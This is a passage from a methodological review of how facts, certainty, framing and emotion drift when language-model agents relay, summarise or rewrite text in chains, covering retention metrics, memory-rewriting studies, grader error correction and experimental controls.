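The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. The share of scientific findings whose certainty had changed jumped after the first rewrite and then leveled off. The share of radiology sentences that had become more certain kept rising, from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to "may be present" and then to "are present".

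One possible reason, according to *From 'May' to 'Is'*, is that the radiology texts had more markers of uncertainty to lose in repeated rewriting, with 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the scientific sentences were much longer, averaging 29 words compared with about 11 in the radiology reports. If the sampled sentences were typical, a sentence of either kind had about half a marker on average, which makes the explanation less convincing.

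The measure may account for some of the leveling off, because it counts a sentence as soon as it becomes more certain than the source, and further strengthening doesn't change the count. The full range of scores moved toward greater certainty between the first and fifth rewrites in all four tasks, which suggests that some sentences kept strengthening after they were counted. Researchers should therefore report the size of the change at each hop as well as how many texts have changed.

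### Ten texts drawn toward the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that certainty moved in both directions. They wrote ten texts of about 55 to 60 words on artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from heavily hedged ("might be considered by some") to absurdly certain ("not opinion but mathematical fact"). They sent each text through 100 chains of 100 hops. The model was again Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructed to share the important parts.

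On a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (completely certain), the average scores for the ten texts ranged over 4.81 points at the start and 0.60 points at the end, when they were near 4.4. Hedged texts had become more assertive, and assertive texts less so.

The most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average and the most hedged gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret this difference as a stronger penalty for overclaiming. A simpler explanation is that the most assertive texts started farther from the common endpoint. Starting scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, with the highest 2.8 points above the endpoint and the lowest 2.0 below it.

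This two-way movement can be reconciled with *From 'May' to 'Is'*, where the starting point also mattered. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most certain. The most certain texts in the two studies were also very different. A model has little reason to add doubt to "The right lung is clear", but it might well tone down a claim that weight loss is a "biological certainty".

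A pull toward moderate certainty doesn't explain everything, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about 20% of the already confident scientific findings even more certain. The studies also used different models, instructions and scoring methods. Running both sets of texts under both instructions, with the same pairwise grader, would show which of these differences matters.

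### Finding an attractor

An *attractor* is a state toward which texts move wherever they start. To find one, researchers start chains from very different texts and check whether the final texts are more alike. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured this in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They chose 20 human-written texts that differed widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and passed each through 50 hops. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

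For each property, they fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its first:

end = I + s · start

A text already at the attractor doesn't move. Its score l must satisfy l = I + s · l, so

position: l = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

For example, if texts that start at 2 and 8 end at 4 and 5.5, then s = 1.5/6 = 0.25 and I = 3.5. The attractor is at 3.5/0.75 ≈ 4.7, with a strength of 0.75. Another 50 hops should remove three-quarters of the remaining distance to the attractor. In the sweetener chains, the more hedged and more assertive halves began 3.06 points apart and ended 0.25 apart, which implies a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92.

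Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction when agents continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it. Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other three properties. An attractor therefore depends on the property and the instruction as well as the model.

The method finds attractors very readily because any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, and every combination that Perez and colleagues tried had such a slope. Errors in the starting scores also flatten the line, so a noisy grader can create an apparent attractor when the texts haven't moved. A straight line can describe only one attractor, but the positivity scores of the Llama 3 chains split into two groups. A single line could place the attractor between them, where few texts ended. Researchers should therefore also plot the final scores.

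### Convergence or random wandering?

Distance from the source can't show whether an attractor exists. Suppose four texts start with certainty scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| | Final scores | Average distance from the start | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Wandering | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 2 | 6 |

In both cases the texts moved 2 points on average, but only in the first did they approach a common state.

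Rare wording can also disappear by chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes simple statistical models that repeatedly learn word frequencies from a text and generate a new text from them. In the simplest version, each word's expected frequency stays the same. But a word that makes up 1% of the text has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from a new batch of 100 words. If the new batch replaces the old text entirely, the word can never return. Language models are more complicated, but the loss of a rare hedge still doesn't by itself show that agents favor certainty.

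A researcher needs several starting points, and several chains from each, to distinguish random wandering from movement toward a single attractor. Under random wandering, chains from the same start spread apart, and the averages for different starts don't systematically approach one another. With a single attractor, those averages come together and the spread around them stops growing. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) used shrinking differences between repeated runs as evidence of a common endpoint, but in a different setting, where each generation of models learned from the previous generation's output.

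Repeating a chain from the same source also gives a baseline for comparing chains from different sources. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini extend its own text for 30 steps. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. If chains from two different sources also end in different groups about 35% of the time, the choice of source may have made no difference.

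The sweetener chains meet this test fairly well. The ten averages converged, but the reported statistics imply that the starting text still explained about 14% of the variation among the 1,000 endings, so a weak trace of the original wording remained after 100 hops.

### Perspectives, arguments and emotions

A text's framing can drift as well as its certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara's third study used a balanced text on personal data, in which one perspective stressed the benefits of access, another the risks, and a third the trust of the people concerned. After 100 hops, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%.

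A model also rated the framing on a scale from 1 (views that people hold) to 5 (an analytical framework). The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. Phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes" tended to be replaced by references to pillars or principles, so readers could no longer see that people disagreed. Ratings for advocacy rose much less, from 1.04 to 1.88.

The study used a single source text and a crude count of perspectives, which treated a perspective as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords. This method has the same weakness as string recall. A better grader would check whether each position is still present and whether the text still attributes it to someone.

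Different instructions can shift framing in different directions. In Fernandez (2026), *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, one agent reported a political claim, a second evaluated it and a third rated its truthfulness. Fernandez measured the distance between the average embeddings of the evaluations for true, half-true and false claims. Asking the second agent for a balanced evaluation reduced the distance by 28%, having it copy its input unchanged preserved the distance, and asking it to look for signs of credibility increased the distance by 45%. A standard format can make evaluations look alike without removing any distinction between the claims, so the distances alone don't prove a loss. A larger distance doesn't mean better judgment either, because the search for credibility also pushed the final ratings toward "true".

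Ghafouri and Ferrara's fourth study tracked arguments about housing and a controversial campus speaker, with two strong and two weak arguments in each text. After 100 hops, the strong arguments kept 25% of their keywords and the weak ones 14%, while arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well. When the arguments were relayed alone, the weak ones kept 15 percentage points more and the strong ones 3 points more. With only four arguments of each kind, however, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

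The fifth study used social media posts about leaving a job. Five posts with increasing emotional intensity all became calmer:

| Post | Intensity at start (1 to 7) | After 100 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as convergence toward a common low intensity of about 2, but the final averages still span 2.6 points. Fitting Perez and colleagues' line to the table gives an attractor at about 0.5, below the lowest possible score of 1. The chains clearly reduced emotional intensity, but these five posts don't establish a shared endpoint.

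Other posts each expressed one emotion. After 100 hops, a model still recognized the original emotion in 96% of the anxious posts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones, but in only 32% of the hopeful posts and 4% of the disgusted ones. After one more handoff, with an instruction to share the post with a human reader, the figure for anxiety fell to 27%, and most of the anxious posts had become hopeful. A test that stops before the final message to a person would not detect this change.

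The grader had to choose one of five emotions, none of them neutral, so some posts labeled hopeful may have become bland rather than hopeful. That can't explain the whole change in the anxious posts, because a separate seven-point rating of how positive or negative they were also rose from below 3 to above 5.

### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara repeated their reader experiment with each of the other kinds of text. Readers found the sweetener texts more credible after they had been relayed. On a seven-point scale, the credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also considered the relayed texts' level of confidence more appropriate.

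Relaying roughly halved factual recall in the separate experiment with the library article. The two results suggest that relayed text can seem more trustworthy while informing people less, but no experiment measured both effects on the same text. Readers of the library article also noticed that something was missing and rated the relayed version as less sufficient. Only 1% of them could identify the councilman who had opposed the project, while 78% knew its cost.

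Relaying also worsened some impressions. Ratings of how fairly the campus speaker text presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Support for hosting the speaker barely changed, but readers became less confident in their own positions. Emotional posts seemed less genuine after the relay.

The gain in credibility may also depend on how unusual the original texts were. Readers saw one heavily hedged text and one extremely assertive one. Both scored below the middle of the scale before any relay, and moderate wording would probably make either sound more sensible. A better test would start with a text whose certainty matches the evidence, then compare the source with readers' answers about how likely the claim is to be true and who made it.

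## Testing what the next agent can do with what it was given

Counting surviving facts gives every loss the same weight. In the water brief, the age of the tested homes and the fifth reviewer's suspicion each count as one fact, but losing the suspicion does far more harm to a council deciding what to test first. To measure how much harm a loss does, a researcher can give the relayed text to another agent, set it tasks with known answers, and score its answers.

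The score means little by itself, because the agent might have done just as well without the text. The researcher therefore runs the same model on the same tasks twice more, once with the original record and once with nothing. If N, R and F are the scores with nothing, with the relayed text and with the full record, then

share of benefit retained = (R − N) / (F − N)

Suppose an agent answers 20 questions about what the town should do next. It gets 6 right with no brief, 12 with the relayed version and 18 with the original. The relayed version has kept (12 − 6)/(18 − 6), or 50%, of the original's benefit. Dividing 12 by 18 would give 67%, which is too high because it includes the six answers the agent could get right without a brief.

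The measure is reliable only when the gap between N and F is wide. If an agent scores 17 with nothing and 18 with the full record, one lucky answer moves the share from 0% to 100%. The choice of tasks also determines which losses affect the score. If no question depends on the treatment plant, losing the fifth reviewer does not lower the score.

A bad note can also be worse than no note. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, models received a note that gave a wrong shopping total and left out the purchases needed to correct it. They then received a message identifying the wrong subtotal. Four of the eight models gave wrong answers more often with this note than with a blank one. Grok 4.3 gave wrong answers in 57% of cases with the note and never with a blank one. The other four declined to answer, but when the answer form required a number, they repeated the old total in 72% to 100% of cases. A count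 of right answers would not show this harm because the models gave none with either note.

### Eight lives for one agent or for a chain

A good task for this test is nearly impossible without the record and easy with it. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds that meet this condition. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. None of these rules appear on the screen. An agent plays for one "life", which ends when it runs out of moves, triggers a fatal rule or reaches the goal. The agent scores 0 to 5 marks for its progress.

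Each world also has a designer's note, which fits all the rules into 300 characters. Liu kept a world only if deepseek-v4.1-flash usually reached the goal with this note and rarely without it. In the 56 worlds, the model succeeded in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without. The names in the worlds are made-up words, and each life starts from a different layout, so an agent can't rely on its training or copy a predecessor's moves.

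Several designer's notes contained every rule but failed this check until someone reworded them. The failed versions would have received full marks if they had been scored by counting facts.

Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain wrote a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The table gives average scores over lives five to eight. Its last column gives the life at which the single agent reached the chain's eighth-life score.

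| Model | No information | Chain of eight | One agent, full history | Benefit retained | Equivalent life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 81% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 74% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 60% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 52% | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 70% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 61% | 3.0 |

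All six models did worse in a chain than as a single agent. For four of them, a chain of eight agents reached the level a single agent reached after about four lives, and the other two did worse than that. The chains learned more slowly but were still improving in the last life.

If the designer's note counted as the full record, gpt-5.6-luna's share would drop from 52% to 19%, because that model rarely works out the rules even when it keeps its whole history. The 52% reflects only losses from the handoffs, while the 19% also reflects rules the model never discovered.

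### Notes written from notes

Liu used two further kinds of chain to locate the loss. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each new agent received a 300-character note whose writer could read the complete record. Comparing these chains with the original two conditions splits the loss into three parts, which the table gives in marks for the ten worlds where each model lost most.

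| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused little or no loss. For the two strongest models, 82% and 70% of the loss came from writing each note from only the previous note and a single life. A writer that can also read the record can restore information missing from the last note, because the data processing inequality doesn't limit it to what that note contains.

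These percentages may be too high, because Liu picked the worlds with the widest gaps. Some of the original chains probably did badly there by chance, so a fresh chain would tend to do better regardless of what its writer could read. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol had lost, or 61%.

Giving the note writer better instructions did not raise the score the way writing from the record did. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes and 1.57 when the writer had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, slightly above the 3.47 for 300-character notes written from the record.

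Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has worked out, and some rules take several lives to work out. An agent may leave out a clue it can't yet interpret, so the next agent can't combine that clue with its own. The results fit this explanation. Worlds that gpt-6.1-sol solved within two lives lost only 0.03 marks in the chain, while those it solved after the fourth life or never lost 1.01. When a note had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. A recall test that starts from a finished brief can't detect this loss, because the agents have nothing left to discover.

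### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Agents that work for a long time often keep a file of lessons from past tasks and rewrite it as they finish new ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores such files by how well an agent solves tasks with them. On a simulated shopping site, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 past examples. With lessons from 128 examples, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory.

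In a later version, four newer models managed their own memory over 400 updates while working through a stream of grid puzzles. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

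The best of several scores is partly luck, so later scores are likely to be lower even if the memory doesn't change. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point, although the paper describes every model as falling to or below it.

Ten repeated runs with GPT-5.4 give firmer evidence. The model solved 38.6% of the puzzles with no memory and 76.6% with the raw solutions to earlier puzzles in its prompt. When it instead used lessons it had rewritten after every puzzle, it solved 51.8% after 100 updates, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400. The lessons retained 35%, 6% and 12% of the benefit of the raw solutions at those three points.

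In the paper's most striking result, GPT-5.4 was retested on 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. After repeatedly rewriting lessons based on correct solutions to them, it solved only about 54%. (The abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.) Part of that drop may come from choosing puzzles the model had already solved, since it won't necessarily solve them again on a second attempt. Comparing two memories built from the same solutions avoids this problem. Over ten runs, accuracy was 70.0% when the model processed the solutions in a batch and 55.8% when it updated its lessons after each one.

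Zhang and colleagues also restricted what the model could do at each update. When it could add lessons but not change old ones, accuracy after 400 updates was 50.0%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary rewriting. Letting it delete lessons as well raised accuracy to 64.0%. When it could not delete lessons or see the old ones while writing new ones, accuracy was 70.0%. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it raised accuracy by about 7 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. The benefit of hiding them disappeared when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles, so the result depends on how often an agent updates.

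A growing memory also makes the prompt longer, which could harm accuracy by itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with unsolved puzzles. Lengthening it from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.4, and both drops could be due to chance. With solved puzzles as padding, going from 251,000 to 733,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 2 points for each of three models.

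This control can't show how much the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy. GPT-5.4 solved 28.2% with the shorter padding, well below the 38.6% it solved with no memory in the main runs, so length may have some effect. The raw solutions are a better control because they also accumulated over the 400 steps, and accuracy with them did not decline.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), agents succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks when given records of past attempts, 49.0% when given lessons drawn from them, and 49.3% when given both. But *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that editing a memory shared between users worked better than only adding to it. Agents in that system retrieved five entries at a time, so near-duplicates could crowd out useful advice. Rewriting a memory may help agents if it removes clutter, but it may hurt their performance if it replaces the only copy of the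 evidence.

### What links to the evidence repaired

An agent can keep both the lessons and the evidence, as with the linked lessons in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. DeepSeek-v4-flash averaged 79.5 across eight sets of tasks with no memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with linked lessons.

An average can hide tasks that a memory spoils, so the study reports two rates:

gain = share of tasks solved with memory, among those the agent usually fails without it

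regression = share of tasks failed with memory, among those the agent usually solves without it

The links lowered regression from 6.5% to 4.5%. But when the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, so a single failure is weak evidence that the memory caused it. To find clearer cases, they took tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without memory and then failed with one of five memory systems. A grading model traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent had followed.

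The links mainly reduced failures caused by wrong lessons, or by lessons applied where they didn't belong, which fell from 26 to 13. Failures from overlooking a better lesson fell only from 10 to 9, and failures from misusing a valid lesson rose from 2 to 6, though these numbers are small.

Part of the improvement may have come from the instructions. Agents with links were also told when to check a lesson against its source, and they outscored agents that had only the lessons, even in runs where they didn't open any records.

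### Equally short, equally accurate reports

Two reports of equal length and accuracy can leave an agent with different amounts to look up, depending on which facts they contain. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) analyze this in the 31 October version of *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. In their example, a service center has twelve appointments and can handle only eleven itself. Some appointments have a suitable outside provider, named in the appointment's record, and one such provider is enough to complete the schedule.

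An agent that reads an appointment's record can send the coordinator a yes-or-no answer to either "Is this particular provider available?" or "Is any provider available?" Both answers are accurate and equally short, but only a yes to the first question lets the coordinator complete the schedule at once. After a yes to the second, the coordinator knows which record to open but still has to open it to get the provider's name.

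The difference grows with the number of appointments. Suppose the center can handle 99 of 100 appointments. Each has a 10% chance of having an outside provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. By the formulas of Ao and colleagues, reports on a particular provider let the coordinator finish immediately about 9.5% of the time. Otherwise it has to open records until it finds a provider, which takes 9.1 reads on average over all cases and 100 at worst. With reports on any provider, the coordinator almost never finishes immediately, but it never needs more than one read. A test that scored only immediate answers would give a higher score to reports on a particular provider, even though they require about nine times as much reading.

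Reports can also duplicate each other. Suppose two providers must share a time slot, and there are 100 slots, made up of ten days with ten hours each. If both agents report the day and the days match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the day and the other the hour, only one slot could suit both, and two checks are enough. In each case, both agents send one of ten possible values. (When a match is rare, two reports of the day have an advantage of their own, because different days rule it out at once.)

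Ao and colleagues tried three reporting plans with language-model agents on 24 service assignments. Every plan led to 24 correct decisions. The coordinator needed an average of 1.58 further reads when all the agents reported whether any provider was available, 1.46 when all reported on a particular provider, and 1.00 when the plan assigned some agents to each question.

### Missing information or poor use of it

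When the next agent fails, the text may lack something it needs, or the agent may have used the text badly. Ao and colleagues separate these causes. If H is everything the agent has in hand, its risk of a wrong decision is

risk = V(H) + e(H)

V(H) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve using H, and e(H) is the extra risk from not making the best use of H. A better model or a second look at H can reduce e(H), but reducing V(H) requires new information.

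Ao and colleagues tested agents on eight service assignments. A planner that saw only the reports got five right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the records got all eight right, after an average of 2.25 further reads. They also calculated the best possible decision from each set of reports. The planner and the first reviewer made that decision every time, so e(H) was zero and more thought about the same reports could not have helped. The lowest risk achievable from the reports averaged 45%.

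That calculation requires a list of all the situations that could have produced a report, with their probabilities. A researcher who generates the sources from templates may have such a list, but it rarely exists for ordinary text. A rough substitute is to give the same text to several strong models. Apart from sampling error, the lowest error rate among them is an upper limit on V(H). If a weak model's error rate is much higher than this limit, most of its failures come from poor use of the text.

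### Good scores despite lost facts

A capable agent can often solve a task even when the relay has lost facts, by looking them up again, inferring them from what remains, or recalling them from its training. A good score therefore doesn't prove that the relay preserved those facts.

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Shuyu Liu, 2026) measured how often agents looked things up again after losing part of their context. The agents had 24 turns to complete a planning task, and a program deleted older parts of their context until a fifth remained. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of the tasks with its full context and 85% with the shortened one, a difference well within chance, but its lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9. In another test, replacing useful facts in the retained text with irrelevant ones raised lookups by 57%, again without a detectable change in completion. Lookups did not increase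 in a simulated household where the agent could see what it needed by looking around again.

The same thing happens when one agent takes over another's work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted Qwen3.6-27B while it was fixing software and had another copy continue from the same files. With the files alone, the second copy solved 46.4% of the tasks in a median of 99 steps. With a summary of the earlier work, it solved 51.4% in a median of 53 steps, though the increase in tasks solved could be due to chance. With the full log, it solved 52.5% in a median of 41 steps.

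The formula for retained benefit also works for effort. The full log saved 58 steps and the summary saved 46, so the summary kept about 79% of the saving. When Devstral, a weaker model, took over the same work, the summary kept 51%.

Researchers should therefore report lookups and steps next to the task score. They can also run a version of the test in which the next agent has no tools and the facts are invented, so that it can't look them up or remember them. If the score in that version stays high while question recall on the same text is low, the agent either didn't need the missing facts or inferred them from the rest of the text.

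## Checking the graders, baselines and controls

A grader's mistakes distort a survival curve in the same way as they distort the share of supported claims. Let R be the true share of facts that survive, s the share of surviving facts that the grader finds (its *sensitivity*), and f the share of lost facts that it wrongly reports as present (its *false-positive rate*). Then

reported retention = s·R + f·(1 − R)

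With s = 95% and f = 10%, the grader would report:

| True retention | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported retention | 95% | 52.5% | 27% | 14% | 10% |

Grader errors make the measured retention curve start too low and end too high. The grader marks 5% of the facts as missing from the original text, before any agent has relayed it. When no facts remain, it still marks 10% as present, and a researcher could mistake the resulting plateau for facts that survive repeated relaying.

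False positives matter most when few facts survive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from content moderation. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false.

If a grader is equally likely to mark a lost detail as retained whatever its type, its false-positive rate can't be higher than the lowest retention it reports for any type, apart from chance. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, retention ended below 25% for several types of detail, so such false positives can't fully explain the overall plateau at 34%.

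### Correcting the score with hand-labeled facts

Solving the equation for R gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

R = (reported retention − f) / (s − f)

In the example, a reported 27% becomes (27 − 10)/(95 − 10) = 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as graders. The formula works only if the grader beats chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, and it works badly if the grader barely does. When s exceeds f by only 20 points, a one-point error in the reported score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

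To estimate s and f, people label facts as present or absent in a random sample of messages, without seeing the grader's answers. The facts they label present are used to estimate s and those they label absent to estimate f, so the sample needs plenty of both. It should cover the whole chain, because few facts are missing at early hops and few remain at late ones.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to check GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. People had labeled 164 pairs, 70 as similar and 94 as not. GPT-5.4 recognized 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly accepted three of the others (3.2%). With only three such errors, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If this grader measured 10% retention at a late hop, the corrected figure would be 8%, but the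 uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone would allow anything from 1% to 10%. Labeling more lost facts would narrow the range. If the grader marked none of 300 lost facts as retained, its false-positive rate would probably be below 1%.

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same wherever the researcher applies them. But late messages may be shorter and vaguer than early ones, and the grader may be more accurate on some formats than others. Suppose it finds 98% of the surviving facts in prose but 92% in JSON, and never marks a lost fact as present. Two chains that both kept 90% of their facts would appear about 5 points apart. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any use of one set of error rates for several models, and warns that a small remaining bias can decide a close comparison. The researcher should check the rates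 separately for each format and for early and late hops.

Chance can also push a reported score below f, which makes the corrected score negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. Doing this separately for each chain would create false retention, because chains with nothing left would score zero or higher, and so average above zero. Pooling the chains before correcting the score is better.

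If a grader finds no altered facts in a chain, that result can't set even an upper limit on the true rate of alteration unless someone has tested the grader on known alterations. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked conversations with transaction agents reported no defects in one batch. Without human labels, the true defect rate in that batch could not be bounded.

The human labels can be wrong too. DelibTrace's annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical, and the correction would treat such judgments as the truth. Annotators should agree more about whether a message states a particular fact than about whether the fact matters.

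### Five controls

Even with a perfect grader, researchers need something to compare the result with. The controls below are listed in the order they would normally need them.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Score the untouched source | The first agent lost facts that the grader had merely failed to find |
| Use one grader throughout, separate from the relaying models | One model relays facts better, when its chain merely had a more generous grader |
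| Have one agent work alone for as many steps | Handoffs caused a loss that repeated rewriting causes anyway |
| Run the agents without contact | Discussion produced agreement that already existed |
| Repeat identical runs | A change to the system caused a difference that arose by chance |

Ghafouri and Ferrara's reader experiment included the first control by having some people read the original article. Without that control, the relay would have appeared to lower readers' accuracy by 58 points rather than 39. A researcher can also ask the same questions about a brief with the planted facts removed. Any right answers must then come from guessing, inference or prior knowledge.

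Zeng's fixed grader, DeepSeek, was also one of the relaying models, so string recall was a useful independent check.

The single-agent control can be the same experiment as the chain. If every agent is a fresh copy of one model with the same instruction and no memory, a chain of 100 agents is one model rewriting its own output 100 times. The comparison is informative only if the single agent keeps its history, or if the agents in the chain differ in their models, instructions or roles.

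In a control for a network of agents, each agent should start with the same evidence as in the real run and revise its own work alone for the same number of rounds. DelibTrace's agents lost far fewer facts when revising alone than in discussion.

Researchers should run the same chain several times before claiming that a change to the system had an effect. If retention often differs by 8 points between identical chains, a 5-point gain in one run with a new prompt may be due to chance.

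### A rumor chain under three instructions

The instruction can produce a result that a researcher then attributes to the agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested this on a rumor chain from *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The original study passed ten short stories along chains of 15 agents, each told to retell the story accurately in its own words. It ran each story ten times and had three kinds of grader judge whether the messages still conveyed the same information. The table gives the share of messages that each kind of grader judged distorted.

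| Relaying model | GPT-4 and Claude 3 as graders | Embedding similarity below 0.74 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 76% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 0.07% | 0% | 9.5% |

On the GPT-3.5 chains, the result varied by 38 points depending on the grader. On the GPT-4 chains, both automatic methods found almost no distortion, while human graders found it in nearly a tenth of the messages. GPT-4 helped grade its own chains, but the embedding score missed the distortion too, so GPT-4's bias toward its own output can't fully explain the gap.

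Liu and colleagues concluded that agents pass on information relatively accurately compared with people. But no people relayed these stories, so the comparison relies on earlier research with other material.

For the audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* used a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024 and 20 of the original texts. It ran 100 chains, five per text, under each of three instructions: to be as accurate as possible, simply to relay the message, or to be as inaccurate as possible.

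The paper plots each message's similarity to the original. It reports that similarity declined faster without the accuracy instruction, with a coefficient of 0.011. If this is the extra loss per handoff, as the wording suggests, it adds up to about 0.16 over 15 handoffs. The coefficient comparing agents with no accuracy instruction to those told to be inaccurate was 0.044 (p = 0.079), which implies a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.093. The interval includes zero but also differences much larger than the estimate, so the audit doesn't show that the two groups performed equally.

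*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the high fidelity reported in earlier work came from the prompt rather than a natural tendency of the agents. Its experiment does show that the accuracy instruction matters, but it tested GPT-3.5, whereas the high fidelity in the original study came mainly from GPT-4. People had judged GPT-3.5's messages distorted 46% of the time even with the instruction. Running GPT-4 without the instruction would be a more direct test.

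Changing an instruction also changes the prompt's wording, which could itself affect the result. The audit checked for this in another experiment, on fake news. Removing an order to show confirmation bias had reduced the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%. When the researchers changed five words in each prompt without changing its meaning, a gap of 16 percentage points remained.

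An accuracy instruction is acceptable in some studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* addresses claims that agents behave like human societies, and it exempts studies that only examine how a particular group of machines behaves. A company whose agents always receive such an instruction should test them with it, but shouldn't expect the same fidelity from agents that don't receive it.

### The Contagion Tensor and its baseline

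Zewen Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, published in June, proposes a ratio for measuring how strongly agents influence one another. A program sorts each agent's outputs into categories and calculates how far the resulting distribution is from one in which every category is equally common. The measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. A *tensor* (here, a table with three dimensions) stores the distances by type of input, agent and time step. The ratio is

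amplification factor = average distance in the tested condition / average distance in the baseline

The baseline is a group of three agents that receive text and never communicate. Its own ratio is 1 by definition because the numerator and denominator are the same number. As Zewen Liu notes, the paper's interval of 1.000 to 1.000 for this condition is therefore not a measured result.

In simulations without language models, agents that communicated about text averaged 0.84 and agents that communicated about images averaged 1.40. Most of this gap came from a module that added noise and a shift to image outputs, and switching it off lowered the image average to 0.87. Without that test, the gap looked as if images amplified the agents' influence on one another. For any simulation, Zewen Liu recommends finding the part of the program that could produce the effect by design, switching it off while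 keeping everything else fixed, and measuring again.

The paper also ran simulated image agents that never communicated:

| Simulated image agents | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
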